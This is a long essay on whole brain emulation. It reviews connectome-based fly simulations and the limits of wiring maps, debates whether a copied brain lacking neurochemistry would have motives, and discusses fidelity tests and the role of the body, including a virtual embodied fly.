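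The response to sugar was also weak. With the sugar neurons firing 200 times a second, the motor neuron fired only 1.9 times a second, compared with about 93 in Shiu and colleagues' model of another fly's brain. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) used the same female's map, neuron equation and strength per synapse as Minnick and colleagues. His model, built from a version of the data with 41.8 million synapses, gave about half the response of Shiu and colleagues' model. The size of a response can therefore depend heavily on how researchers read a map, even in an untrained model.

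Of the other eight pathways, four worked only in part or under special conditions, and four failed. In most cases, a pathway worked at some level of stimulation if it supplied at least about 2 per cent of its target's input synapses, and failed if it supplied 0.03 per cent or less. Sugar sensors on the legs, for example, supply only 0.02 per cent of the input to the proboscis motor neuron and failed to activate it. Muñoz Arias found the same failure in both the female and the male connectome. Real flies do extend the proboscis when their feet touch sugar, so something missing from the model must carry the signal.

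In one case, biologists know what the map is missing. The giant fibre makes only 13 chemical synapses onto the motor neurons for the jump, counting both sides of the body, which is far too few to make them fire in the model. In a real fly the two cells also have an electrical synapse, which passes current directly between them, but the map doesn't include electrical synapses. Minnick and colleagues added a connection on each side to stand in for it. When this connection was as strong as 104 chemical synapses, the motor neuron responded to some of the giant fibre's spikes, and at 208 it responded to every one.

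### The fly that found its food

Minnick and colleagues then put the network in a simulated body and placed it in nine arenas that held 32 odour sources behind walls. Odours and approaching objects set the activity of the sensory neurons, and the leg motor neurons set the size of the steps in a ready-made walking pattern. Twenty simulated flies, which differed only in their random inputs and starting conditions, searched every arena. They reached 95 per cent of the sources on average, compared with 18 per cent with rewired networks.

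In another test, Minnick and colleagues turned the fly 30 degrees from its original direction, ignored the network's output and replayed the leg commands from each run. The flies reached 2 per cent of the food sources in these replays, compared with 94 per cent when they started from the same angle with their senses working. So the flies were not just following a path that happened to pass the food.

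Something was using the senses to steer, but it was mostly a rule that the researchers had written by hand. The rule compares the odour on the two sides of the head and shortens the steps on the stronger side, which turns the fly towards the source. On that side, the steps shrink to a fraction

1 − 0.8 × e × v

of their normal size, though never below 0.3. Here e runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the odour differs between the two sides. The network supplies v, the valence. This is the balance between output neurons that drive approach and others that drive avoidance in the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells.

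When e is 1, the intact network's valence of 1.41 shortens the steps to 0.3 of normal, the minimum the rule allows. The rewired network's valence of 0.11 shortens them only to 0.91 of normal, so the rewired fly hardly turns. The rule is also much more sensitive to the direction of the odour than the network is. A 1 per cent difference between the two sides brings e almost to 1, but it changes the input to the sensory neurons only from 120 spikes a second on both sides to 120.8 on one and 119.2 on the other.

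Muñoz Arias rebuilt the experiment from the published description to see where the navigation came from. The table gives the average number of sources reached, out of 32.

| Condition | Original experiment | Rebuilt experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 30.25 | 22.8 |
| Shuffled partners | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Mushroom body removed | 3.45 | 2.7 |
| Random walk | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Intact network, odour rule off | not tested | 1.9 |
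| Intact network, valence fixed at 1 | not tested | 23.5 |
| Shuffled partners, valence fixed at 1 | not tested | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body removed, valence fixed at 1 | not tested | 24.8 |

Without the rule, the intact network did no better than a random walk. A shuffled or damaged network did about as well as the intact one when the valence was fixed. In the male connectome, where Muñoz Arias scaled the valence separately for each network, shuffled networks beat the intact one by 23.6 sources to 19.7.

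The rebuilt fly found fewer sources than the original and missed the standard Muñoz Arias had set for a faithful copy, so his exact numbers may not apply to the original. But one of Minnick and colleagues' tests supports the same conclusion. When they fixed the valence at 1.44 in an arena with three sources, flies without a mushroom body reached all three, and flies with rewired networks reached 2.55 on average. Minnick and colleagues accept that the rule computes the turn and that their experiment tests only whether the wiring supplies the valence. The original wiring does supply it, and the rewired network mostly fails to. This is a real effect, but supplying the valence is much less than navigating. The pathway tests are better evidence of what the wiring can do because they don't depend on this rule.

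### Smelling and learning

The valence comes from a part of the network that works quite differently from a real fly's. An odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of a living fly's Kenyon cells, the neurons that represent smells in the mushroom body, but it activated 68 per cent of them in the model. Two odours that stimulated entirely different receptors produced nearly the same pattern, which would make it hard for a brain to tell them apart. The cells that responded most strongly to each odour overlapped by 90 per cent.

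The main cause was a group of 105 excitatory neurons in the antennal lobe, where the fly first processes smells. In a real fly, much of their effect on the next layer passes through electrical synapses. The model has none, and it treats each of their chemical synapses as a full-strength connection. This creates a self-sustaining loop. Once the loop started, two thirds of the Kenyon cells kept firing without any odour.

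Minnick and colleagues fixed the problem by reducing the output of those neurons to 0.15 of its original strength. A typical odour then activated 6.8 per cent of the Kenyon cells. They had written down the rule for choosing the scale before trying any values. But the rule was based on the range seen in real flies, so the result depended on recordings of activity as well as on the wiring.

They also knew that the model wrongly treated one important neuron type, APL, as excitatory. The APL neuron inhibits Kenyon cells and keeps their activity sparse, but software that predicts a neuron's transmitter from microscope images had misclassified it. They kept the error because they wanted to test the map as researchers would read it. When they corrected it in a separate test, the share of active Kenyon cells fell only from 68 to 42 per cent. Muñoz Arias made APL inhibitory and also removed the troublesome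 pathway in the antennal lobe. Without these two changes, odours set off self-sustaining activity in about 7,900 neurons of the female network.

The dense code matters for the learning experiment. Flies learn to avoid an odour when punishment weakens certain synapses between Kenyon cells and the mushroom body's output neurons. Minnick and colleagues added a rule for this weakening and supplied the punishment signal themselves. After six training sessions, the valence had fallen from 1.41 to −0.33, which reversed the steering. All 20 flies had reached the odour before training, and none did afterwards.

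In the unmodified network, though, the flies hadn't really learned about the odour. Punishment without the odour had almost the same effect, because most Kenyon cells fired even without it. In the version with the scaled-down synapses, the flies learned to associate the odour with punishment. None of the 20 flies reached the source after punishment paired with the odour, while all 20 reached it after punishment alone.

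The reversal also depended on how the researchers read the network's output. When they used the total activity of the output neurons instead of the balance between approach and avoidance, at least 19 of the 20 trained flies still reached the odour. The wiring provides synapses suited to this kind of learning, but the researchers supplied the learning rule, the punishment signal and the readout.

### What the wiring does without a steering rule

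Muñoz Arias also ran the female and male connectomes in simulated bodies with as little help as possible. In both, sugar on the mouthparts made the proboscis extend, and pushing a leg joint activated motor neurons that resist the push. Neither connectome could make its body stand, walk on six coordinated legs or fly stably. For walking and stable flight, he had to add controllers that the connectome could send commands to.

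He compared the networks with versions shuffled in several ways, which helps to show how exact a copy has to be. Shuffling partners across the whole nervous system stopped the feeding response. Keeping every connection but shuffling the synapse counts among each neuron's outputs stopped it or nearly stopped it. But the response survived when he shuffled partners only within each cell type. Feeding therefore seems to need the right cell types to connect with roughly the right strengths, but not the exact wiring of one fly. The leg reflex was more sensitive to shuffling, and in most of his tests it weakened even when he shuffled only within cell types.

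The two connectomes sometimes gave different results. An approaching object triggered a take-off signal in the male network in all the relevant walking tests, but never in the female one. Some differences come from missing data, such as the female's incomplete left visual system. Others come from the wiring, but with only one animal of each sex, we can't tell whether they reflect sex, individual variation or errors in the maps. The male map has about three times as many synapses as the female one, and much of that difference probably comes from how the two projects detect synapses. Kenyon cells in the female map have 36.6 outgoing synaptic links on average, compared with about 200 in an earlier map of another fly.

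### Why the same wiring can produce different activity

Better maps would remove some of these errors, but they would still leave out things that affect activity, such as the threshold at which each neuron fires. In the standard fly model, 150 excitatory synapses active at once are not quite enough to make a resting neuron fire, but they would be if its threshold were 1 millivolt lower.

The choice of equation can matter as much as the numbers in it. Muñoz Arias looked for a walking rhythm in the circuits that control the legs. With spiking neurons, at most 5 per cent of 4,320 runs showed one. He then used the same wiring maps with a model that tracks smoothly varying firing rates, and gave it a smooth command from the brain. The male network produced a rhythm in 5.25 of its six leg circuits on average, and the female network in three. The review *Connectomes* describes such a simulation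 as a twin of the wiring, run under assumed dynamics, and not of the living brain.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how much information beyond the wiring is needed to predict neural activity. They used pairs of artificial networks. One, the "teacher", stood for the brain. The other, the "student", had the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to input. After they trained the student to match the activity of a small number of the teacher's neurons, it could predict the activity of the others well above chance. The same method failed when the student did not have the wiring.

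This is fairly good news for emulation, because it suggests that researchers with a map could need to record only a small set of neurons. The number they must record depends on how many independent patterns make up the network's activity, not on the network's size. Nobody knows how large that number would be for a human brain. The result also assumes that the map is right and that the student's equations suit the teacher. Real maps contain errors, and real neurons also communicate in ways that no synapse map shows.

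*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this matters in a worm. The researchers stimulated neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the worm's head. They then compared the responses with those from a model that was based on the worm's wiring and allowed signals to travel by every possible route.

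The model did worse than predicting the average response for every pair. When Randi and colleagues adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to fit their measurements, the predictions improved but were still poor. This is partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with. In mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, responses matched the wiring somewhat better, though still not well. The sign of a synapse can also differ from the neuron's overall effect on its partner. One neuron has the machinery to inhibit a partner through its synapse, yet excites it overall because it also releases a peptide.

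These results are compatible with the success of the fly models because the tests measured different things. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested whether activating one group of neurons would switch another on or off. Randi and colleagues looked at how large the response would be in thousands of pairs of neurons, most of which have no strong connection. Even in the worm, pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones. So wiring seems to predict responses well along the strongest routes through a nervous system, but poorly in much of the rest.

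A different kind of uncertainty appears in work on a small circuit that controls stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit, varying the synapse strengths and neuron properties. Versions with very different settings produced virtually indistinguishable activity. It is less clear whether real animals vary this much, and Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of models is the right way to find out. If real animals do vary this much, researchers can't work out a circuit's settings from its wiring and normal activity alone.

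The settings of neurons and synapses matter when conditions change. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) made 100 versions of a similar model, all with the same connections and similar rhythms, then randomly altered their settings. Some versions lost the rhythm more easily than others, but in every version, changing the neurons' ion channels disrupted the rhythm more than changing the synapses by the same percentage. This is a problem for emulations built from a wiring diagram, because synapse counts give a rough idea of synaptic strength but no information about ion channels. An emulation with the wrong channels might behave normally in testing and then fail under conditions that the original brain could handle.

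### From flies to people

Wiring may predict less in people than it does in flies. Mineault points out that patterns of connection are very similar from one fly brain to the next, whereas much of what mammalian cortex does depends on learning. *Reconstructing connectome of the cortical column with biologically-constrained associative learning* (Zhang, Zhang and Stepanyants, 2019) treats the wiring of cortex as a product of learning. It starts with 28,156 neurons and 190 million places where their branches would allow a synapse, then determines the functional connections by loading sequences of memories into the network.

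The fly models rely on stereotypy more than their results might suggest. Shiu and colleagues took their wiring from one fly and tested their predictions on others, which works only because the flies' circuits are so alike. Lappalainen and colleagues combined partial maps into one standard pattern and repeated it across the eye. They also gave every cell of a type the same properties, which reduced the model to 734 free parameters. If two human neurons of the same type differ because of what a person has learned, researchers can't infer one's properties from the other's, and they can't check a map of one person's memories against someone else's brain.

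Learned wiring could also make a human connectome more informative. If experience shapes which neurons connect, a map of someone's cortex would contain some of what they know, which a species-wide pattern would lack. But recovering that knowledge would probably require accurate connection strengths, and synapse counts give only rough estimates of these. The fly's feeding response survived a shuffle of partners within each cell type, but there is little reason to expect a person's memory of a particular street to do so.

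The fly models have also done best where the route from sensation to movement is short. In Muñoz Arias's networks, signals from sugar sensors on the mouthparts reach the feeding motor neuron in two steps. Signals from the legs take three or four, and the excitation that arrives in three steps is 20 to 500 times weaker per cell, too weak to have any effect. Planning a journey or following an argument depends on activity that lasts much longer, passes through many more neurons and builds on activity already under way. In the standard fly model, by contrast, every neuron is silent until the experimenter stimulates some of them.

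## Brain chemistry, motives and the test of a faithful copy

The standard fly brain model stays silent until somebody stimulates it, and a copied human brain that did the same would be a poor copy of a person. In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) argues that a copy made from a wiring diagram might be almost that inert, because it would lack the chemistry behind people's moods and motives.

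### From missing chemicals to missing beliefs

A connectome records which neurons connect and by how many synapses. It leaves out hormones that reach the brain from the adrenal glands and sex organs, and neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how neurons and synapses respond. It even leaves out electrical synapses, which Minnick and colleagues had to imitate by hand in their fly model.

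These chemicals change what a circuit does. According to research that Mandelbaum cites, a neuromodulator can make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts, and it can turn a whole circuit on or off. In the worm *C. elegans*, every neuron and synapse is subject to such effects. In people, testosterone predicts aggression, and drugs can quickly bring on sleep, calm, excitement or hallucinations, probably without altering any connections. Two brains with the same connectome could therefore be in very different psychological states.

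If wiring doesn't determine a person's psychology, Mandelbaum thinks we have to accept one of two views. The first is the biological theory of consciousness, on which experience depends on the particular machinery of living brains, including the way they convert signals between electrical and chemical form. On this view, a copy running on a computer would not be conscious. The second, which he calls subneural functionalism, is a form of functionalism that places the important causal roles below the level of whole neurons, perhaps among molecules. The copy might then be conscious, but its makers would need far more data, and emulation would lose much of its appeal as a route to AI.

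One argument for the biological theory comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who draws on a memory experiment by George Sperling. People briefly saw three rows of four letters and could report only three or four of the twelve. But when a cue given after the letters had vanished told them which row to report, they could report three or four letters from that row, whichever row it was. So they must have briefly held about nine or more of the letters in memory. Block concludes that people consciously see more than they can report, and that consciousness can't simply be availability for report. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is one of the few live options, not that it is true.

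Finally, Mandelbaum supposes that the biological theory is true only of consciousness, so that the copy can process information but feels nothing. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so the copy might have no desires, and so would do nothing on its own. It might not even have beliefs. On many theories, part of what makes a state a belief is that it combines with desires to produce action. For example, believing there is milk in the fridge leads you to go there only if you want milk. Mandelbaum adds that evidence against our beliefs hurts, and that some theorists treat this as part of what a belief is. He concludes that uploads without beliefs or desires would be giant calculators that nobody knew how to motivate.

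### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson accepts part of this argument in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*. He agrees that nobody knows which things are conscious. He also agrees that wiring alone probably wouldn't be enough, but says nearly everyone who discusses emulation has long expected this. He rejects the idea that an unfeeling copy would be useless. By his definition, an emulation has the same input-output behaviour as the original brain, so it would take a job, follow instructions and respond to incentives as the original person would. Employers today can't check whether their staff have real beliefs and motives, and they don't need to.

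A commenter on Hanson's post, who had once been Mandelbaum's student, objected that Hanson had misread the last step. Mandelbaum isn't describing a copy that behaves exactly like a person and secretly feels nothing. He asks whether your connectome would duplicate you if the copy were "a sickly sloth" while you were full of energy, and that is a difference in behaviour. The commenter is right about this, since Mandelbaum says outright that uploads without motivation would not act on their own. (The commenter also thought that Mandelbaum's argument probably fails.)

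Hanson and Mandelbaum are therefore talking about different things. Mandelbaum means whatever running a connectome would produce, while Hanson means a successful emulation, which by definition would be a sloth only if the original person was one. Hanson's definition requires only that inputs and outputs match. This is weak equivalence, a lower standard than the one in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, though it might be enough for an employer.

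### Whether a model can include the chemistry

Mandelbaum's argument mixes three claims: that wiring alone isn't enough to copy a mind, that no practical model could capture the brain's chemistry, and that motivation requires feeling.

Defenders of emulation accept that bare wiring isn't enough. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* lists hormones and other modulatory systems among the features any viable emulation must include. The workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap favoured levels of detail extending to neurotransmitter concentrations. Mandelbaum treats progress towards emulation as a matter of mapping the wiring, so he is criticising a narrower plan than its defenders propose. His criticism does fit most existing models, which Zanichelli and colleagues report still largely omit neuromodulation.

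Mandelbaum is more careful about whether anyone could model the chemistry. He says that *if* a copy has to be accurate molecule for molecule, emulation will be out of reach for a very long time and may be too much for any computer. But a chemical can affect how a neuron behaves without each of its molecules mattering. The model neuron in the fly simulations, for example, fires from rest if at least 162 excitatory synapses are active at once. If a neuromodulator made every synapse 20 per cent stronger, the neuron would need only 135, so 150 active synapses, previously too few, would make it fire. If the neuromodulator made every synapse 20 per cent weaker, the neuron would need 203, and 200 would no longer be enough.

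To capture this effect, a model needs one extra number per neuron for how much the chemical scales its inputs, and a rule for how that number changes. Real neuromodulators do much more than scale inputs, but many possible models fall between a wiring diagram and a copy of every molecule, and Mandelbaum's term "subneural functionalism" covers nearly all of them.

Biologists have started to map this chemistry in the worm. In *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016) used gene expression data to work out which neurons could signal to which others through monoamines, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin. They found a star-shaped network, with a few hubs signalling to many other cells, mostly outside the synaptic wiring. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* is a similar draft map for neuropeptides, which are small protein-like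 signalling molecules. It shows a dense network, and several of its main hubs are neurons that biologists had hardly studied.

Such maps show which cells could communicate, but not how much of a chemical is present at a given moment or exactly what it does. Those things are much harder to measure. Brains use hundreds of neuromodulatory signals, and Zanichelli and colleagues say available sensors detect only a small fraction of them. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, doctoral student Davy Deng points out that researchers have the worm's complete wiring diagram and still can't emulate its brain activity. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

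Peptides may matter less in mammals than in the worm. Randi and colleagues note that peptide signals travel by diffusion, which suits a very small animal, and that the size of a mammal's brain may limit their speed, strength and reach. But other chemicals, including dopamine, act over large areas of mammalian brains.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives deeper reasons for doubt in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He mainly argues that consciousness depends on being alive. Because he separates consciousness from intelligence, this could be true even if a copy thought exactly as the original did. But some of his evidence is about how brains work. Nitric oxide, which carries signals between neurons, passes freely through cell membranes, so an artificial neuron would have to detect it in more places than Seth considers feasible. Some spikes seem to protect a neuron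 from a build-up of damaging forms of oxygen, so a model that treats spikes only as messages might leave these out. Drawing on work by Rosa Cao, Seth argues that evolution has entangled the brain's functions with its chemistry and metabolism. If he is right, the brain may lack the separation of scales that emulation depends on, and a simplified copy would think differently and perhaps feel nothing.

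These examples make emulation look more demanding, but they don't show that it is impossible. A model that tracked the concentration of nitric oxide in cubes 10 micrometres wide would need about 1.2 trillion cubes to cover a human brain, or roughly one for every 80 synapses. Experiments could test whether cubes of that size are too coarse. Seth himself describes new measures of whether knowing a system's fine details improves predictions of its large-scale behaviour, and he says that his arguments don't rule out a silicon mind. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, adds that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems, in which case a machine could perhaps have them too.

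### Whether motivation needs feeling

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, distinguishes two versions of the view that consciousness needs biology. On the first, ordinary computers can't achieve some ability or type of behaviour that consciousness requires. He finds this speculative, since fast digital computers can closely approximate a great many other processes. On the second, computers could achieve every such ability and behaviour and still not be conscious. This has the odd result that consciousness plays no important part in an animal's psychology.

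Mandelbaum's conclusion that uploads wouldn't act depends on the version about abilities, which Sperling's experiment doesn't support. The cue works because the brain briefly keeps information about all three rows. A good emulation would keep it too, and would report three or four letters from whichever row was cued, whether or not it had any experience of the others. Block's more recent "meat hypothesis" doesn't support that version either. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes the hypothesis as the idea that consciousness may depend on biological mechanisms beneath the brain's computations. If those mechanisms make no difference to the computations, a copy without them would still think as the original did.

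Mandelbaum also makes an assumption that weakens his conclusion. He grants, for the sake of argument, that a computer could in principle calculate every neural event. Those events include the ones that make a thirsty person get up and walk to the fridge, so a model that calculated them all correctly would make its body do the same. If the copy felt nothing, some philosophers would refuse to call its state a desire, but the state would still have all the effects of a desire. The lack of feeling would keep the copy in its chair only if feelings affected neurons in a way that no calculation of neural events could capture, and Mandelbaum doesn't argue that they do.

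The sloth remains a real possibility for a different reason. A copy may lack drive if its makers leave out the chemistry that gives a person drive, or model it badly. This could happen whichever theory of consciousness is true, and tests might detect it.

### Testing a copy against the original

One possible standard is the roadmap's grade for a copy that can fill the original person's role in society. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, adopted it to discuss emulation without settling questions about consciousness. But friends and colleagues mostly see behaviour, so a good imitation might also pass. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the field lacks standard criteria for evaluating emulations, and that predicting neural activity isn't a sufficient test.

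Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose using tests to choose an emulation's level of detail as well as to check the result. Builders must decide how many parts to divide each neuron into, how precisely to store each number, and how short to make each time step. More detail usually improves accuracy but requires more computation, and halving the time step typically doubles it. If the step is too long, neurons can fire together when they shouldn't, and this artificial synchrony disappears as the step gets shorter. Builders could therefore run the same brain with shorter and shorter time steps until the results stop changing.

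Some of the proposed tests compare the network's activity with the original brain's. They cover how often neurons fire, the intervals between spikes, which neurons fire together, and how the network responds to a stimulus. Others come from psychology. In the N-back test, people watch a series of letters and respond when the current letter matches the one N places earlier. In the Stroop test, they name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in green. Builders could also ask the emulation about specific personal memories. Many of these tests record errors and reaction times, so they can check for more than weak equivalence.

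Linssen and Koene define fidelity as how well the copy matches the original, so a copy that outscores the original on a test can be less faithful. If the original person had dyslexia, for example, the copy should have it too.

The match can't be perfect, because brains are noisy. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, compares copying a brain to copying a slot machine. A copy that always gave the same results as the original would be predictable, and a slot machine has to be unpredictable. Shores thinks that noise could eventually make an emulated person very different from the original. This matters more for someone who hopes to survive as an upload than for whether a copy thinks like a human. A slot machine with the same odds is a good copy even if it pays out at different times. Similarly, testers should check whether the copy's scores fall within the range that the original person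 would produce on different days, which would require testing the person several times before the scan.

Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient". Becoming an upload might itself change someone's personality and goals, so they suggest testing the copy immediately. Tests could also miss small effects that add up. Hundreds of places in the genome are associated with intelligence test scores, and each accounts for only a tiny part of the differences between people. The details of cells may work similarly. If so, builders could remove many details one at a time, see no effect from any single removal, and still damage the copy by removing all of them.

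Standard tests could also miss a lack of motivation, because the tester tells the person what to do and a copy that never starts anything by itself could still score well. To detect this, testers would have to observe the copy when nobody was giving it instructions. They could also give it simulated drugs and compare its reactions with the original person's. A model that includes dopamine's average effect in its synapse strengths, but doesn't represent dopamine itself, might behave normally until someone simulated a drug that changes dopamine levels. It might then fail to react because it contains nothing for the drug to change.

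### A copy with the wrong dopamine

Imagine that engineers copy an architect's brain and get all her wiring and memories right. Her dopamine level rose and fell from moment to moment, but the copy's always stays at her average. Nobody has built anything like this, so what follows is partly guesswork.

The copy's representations and operations would probably change least. If its knowledge is stored in the wiring, it would still know how a cantilever works and add up costs by the same method. Its behaviour would depend on the situation. It could answer questions about her childhood correctly and might seem quite normal in an interview, but it might never pick up the pencil if left alone with a half-finished drawing.

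Its memory limits might also change, and here there is some evidence from humans. Linssen and Koene describe the gene COMT, whose protein breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. A common variant of this gene is associated with better working memory, and so is having more dopamine available. Constant dopamine might therefore raise or lower the copy's N-back score, and either change would make it less like her.

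The damage to learning could be greater. Many neuroscientists think that brief rises and falls in dopamine signal that something went better or worse than expected, and that this signal helps determine which synapses change. With constant dopamine, the copy would never get the signal. It might keep repeating a mistake that the architect would have stopped making after one angry call from a client. Its motives could change as well. It would remember how badly she had wanted to win a competition, but the memory might not motivate it to act.

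The copy with constant dopamine has perfect wiring, yet it may be less human-like than a copy with worse wiring. Suppose another copy of the architect has normal dopamine but is missing some synapses. Linssen and Koene point out that missing synapses could erase memories, much like retrograde amnesia. That copy would be a worse match for her, but amnesia is a human condition. The constant-dopamine copy might have a combination of traits that no human has ever had. Linssen and Koene warn that cheap emulations could suffer from mental disorders that don't exist in nature.

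The size of the error matters too. Because the COMT variant is common, a copy with slightly too much or too little dopamine might fall well within normal human variation. Dopamine that never changes is a much bigger error, and its effects would grow. The copy's wiring would match the architect's on the first day, but learning changes synapses, so months of faulty learning would make the wiring wrong as well.

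The engineers might adjust other settings until the copy picks up the pencil and passes its tests. If they left the dopamine as it was, the copy would be a better simulation of the architect but not a better emulation. It would draw because they had tuned it to draw, and in a situation they hadn't tested, it could behave nothing like her.

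## What the body contributes

Even if a copy of the architect's brain modeled dopamine perfectly, it couldn't pick up a pencil without a real or simulated hand. How much else it would lose without a body is a question for embodied cognition, a family of views that the body and its surroundings shape thought or are part of it. In *Embodied and Enactive Approaches to Cognition*, Gallagher contrasts these views with classic cognitivism, which treats thinking as processing representations inside the head.

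People often confuse two arguments that draw on these views. According to the dependence argument, a copied brain needs a suitable body and world to keep working as a human mind. According to the convergence argument, any AI with a body and world like ours would be under pressure to develop a similar cognitive structure, even if nobody copied it from a brain. Dependence doesn't imply convergence. A human heart can't work for long outside a body, yet the same body can run on a mechanical pump of quite different design.

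| | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The body affects much of what the brain does, so a copy needs inputs and outputs like those of a body | The body is part of the mind, so a copy of the brain alone leaves out part of what thinks |
| Convergence | A shared body and world pose shared problems, which favour some shared solutions | A body and world like ours are enough to produce a cognitive structure like ours |

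According to a review of *Evolving Enactivism* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, supporters of embodied cognitive science generally think that the body plays a large causal role in cognition and is a proper part of the cognitive system.

### What a brain in a vat would need

Philosophers often imagine a brain floating in a vat while a computer feeds its nerves the right signals. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) asked what the vat would have to do.

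Keeping a brain alive in a vat would be difficult because blood flow in each part of a healthy brain rises and falls with the activity of the neurons there. Even a brief shortfall can cause dizziness, as when a person stands up too fast. Much of that neural activity starts in the brain, so an outside operator couldn't set the blood supply in advance. The brain and the vat would have to regulate each other, as a brain and body do.

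The vat would also have to imitate the senses. The signals in the optic nerve change whenever the eyes move, so the computer would have to match every fibre's signal to every movement the brain commanded. Thompson and Cosmelli, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, think even the fastest computer couldn't do this, and that the possibilities multiply too quickly to store the answers beforehand. The best solution is to give the brain real sense organs and muscles it can control. The vat would then regulate itself and act on the world, so Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that it would really be a body, though perhaps one made of unusual materials.

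The argument is about consciousness, but it also applies to thinking, because a brain with badly wrong inputs would probably think badly too. An emulation would avoid much of the engineering, though, because simulated neurons don't need oxygen. Its makers would have to model blood flow only where it changes what neurons do.

Sensory input would also be easier to supply to an emulation than to a living brain. A living brain needs the next image within milliseconds, but the makers of an emulation could pause it while the computer worked out what the eyes would see next, and the emulated person wouldn't notice the gap. The computer also wouldn't have to prepare for every possible eye movement, since it could respond to the one the brain had just commanded. Thompson and Cosmelli want the vat's sensors and muscles to be real, but for an emulation, a virtual body could complete the same loop between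 movement and sensation.

A recording of someone's sensory signals would not be good enough, however realistic it was. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio suggested that a brain supplied with realistic bodily signals might have some kind of mind, but probably not a normal one. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro found this confused, because if the signals were exactly right, the mind should be normal. Thompson and Cosmelli answer that most of a brain's inputs result from its own activity, which is unpredictable. Two brains that start out the same will soon diverge, so a recording made for one won't fit the other. It might show the left side of a room just as the other brain turned its eyes to the right.

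All of this supports the weak version of dependence. Ned Block rejects the strong version. He thinks the body merely causes experience, so if the right pattern of brain activity somehow occurred without a body, the experience would occur too. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that a disembodied brain would be like a disembodied stomach, which could go through all its usual internal states without digesting anything.

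Comparing a brain without a body to a stomach without food is less convincing for reasoning than for perception. An empty stomach digests nothing, but a brain that multiplied 17 by 24 without a body would still get 408. Anyone building a copy of a brain would have to supply whatever parts of the body affect it, so it makes little difference to them whether the body is part of the mind or only keeps it working.

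### Is the body the easy part?

Mandelbaum doubts that a copied brain would want anything, but he is much less worried about its body. In *Everything and More*, he accepts that if the embodied view is right, a brain in a vat would not be enough for cognition. He calls this "a small roadblock at most", because it restricts the surroundings an emulation needs, not the hardware it can run on. He argues that anyone able to copy a whole brain could surely add some sensory inputs, motor outputs and objects to interact with.

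This is a good reply to both versions of dependence, as long as a body is the easy part. A simulated fly partly tests this. In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean dust from its antennae, walked on and began to eat. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains where each part of the simulation came from.

Eon simulated the fly's brain with the connectome-based model by Shiu and colleagues. Shiu is the company's head of engineering. The team also ran the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues and passed its activity to the brain model. Eon calls this activity "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. The fly in the video finds its food by taste.

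The team chose the links between brain and body by hand. Virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae, and sugar activates taste neurons. To move the body, the team picked a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain. Two types, DNa01 and DNa02, control turning, another, oDN1, controls forward speed, and a few others control grooming and feeding. These choices rest on earlier experiments with real flies, but Eon admits that it set the strength of each link somewhat arbitrarily, such as how sharply the fly turns when DNa02 fires at a certain rate.

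The walking came from controllers that researchers had trained to imitate real flies. These controllers turn a simple command, such as a speed or direction, into movements of a body with 87 joints, whose shape comes from an X-ray scan of a fly. Eon compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. So the brain model helped determine when the fly walked, turned, groomed and ate, but the connectome contributed very little to its gait, perhaps the most lifelike thing in the video.

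Mandelbaum's reply still partly holds. Eon could use a ready-made body almost unchanged, but connecting it to the brain was much harder. Eon describes choosing how firing rates should change joint movements as a central difficulty. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds, which Eon thinks may be too slow for some behaviours. A resting neuron in this model can reach its threshold in about 4 milliseconds, so activity can pass through several neurons before any feedback arrives from the legs.

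Simulated bodies are also cruder than they look. In *The embodied brain*, Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026) review models of animals from worms to humans and find that many use rigid parts and lack detailed muscles and sense organs. Researchers often leave the strength of the joints' motors as a free parameter because it is hard to measure in an animal. Builders can adjust each free parameter until a faulty simulated brain produces the right movement. Researchers also still struggle to simulate air and water well enough for flight and swimming.

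Mandelbaum's list of what a body must provide also leaves out the inside of the body. Damasio thinks the nervous system continually maps the body's state, and that this underlies the feeling of being a self. The adrenal glands and sex organs produce some of the hormones that Mandelbaum thinks a connectome wrongly omits. A virtual body with eyes and limbs but no glands wouldn't supply them. If hormones matter as much as he argues, part of the hard problem he raises for brain emulation is about the body.

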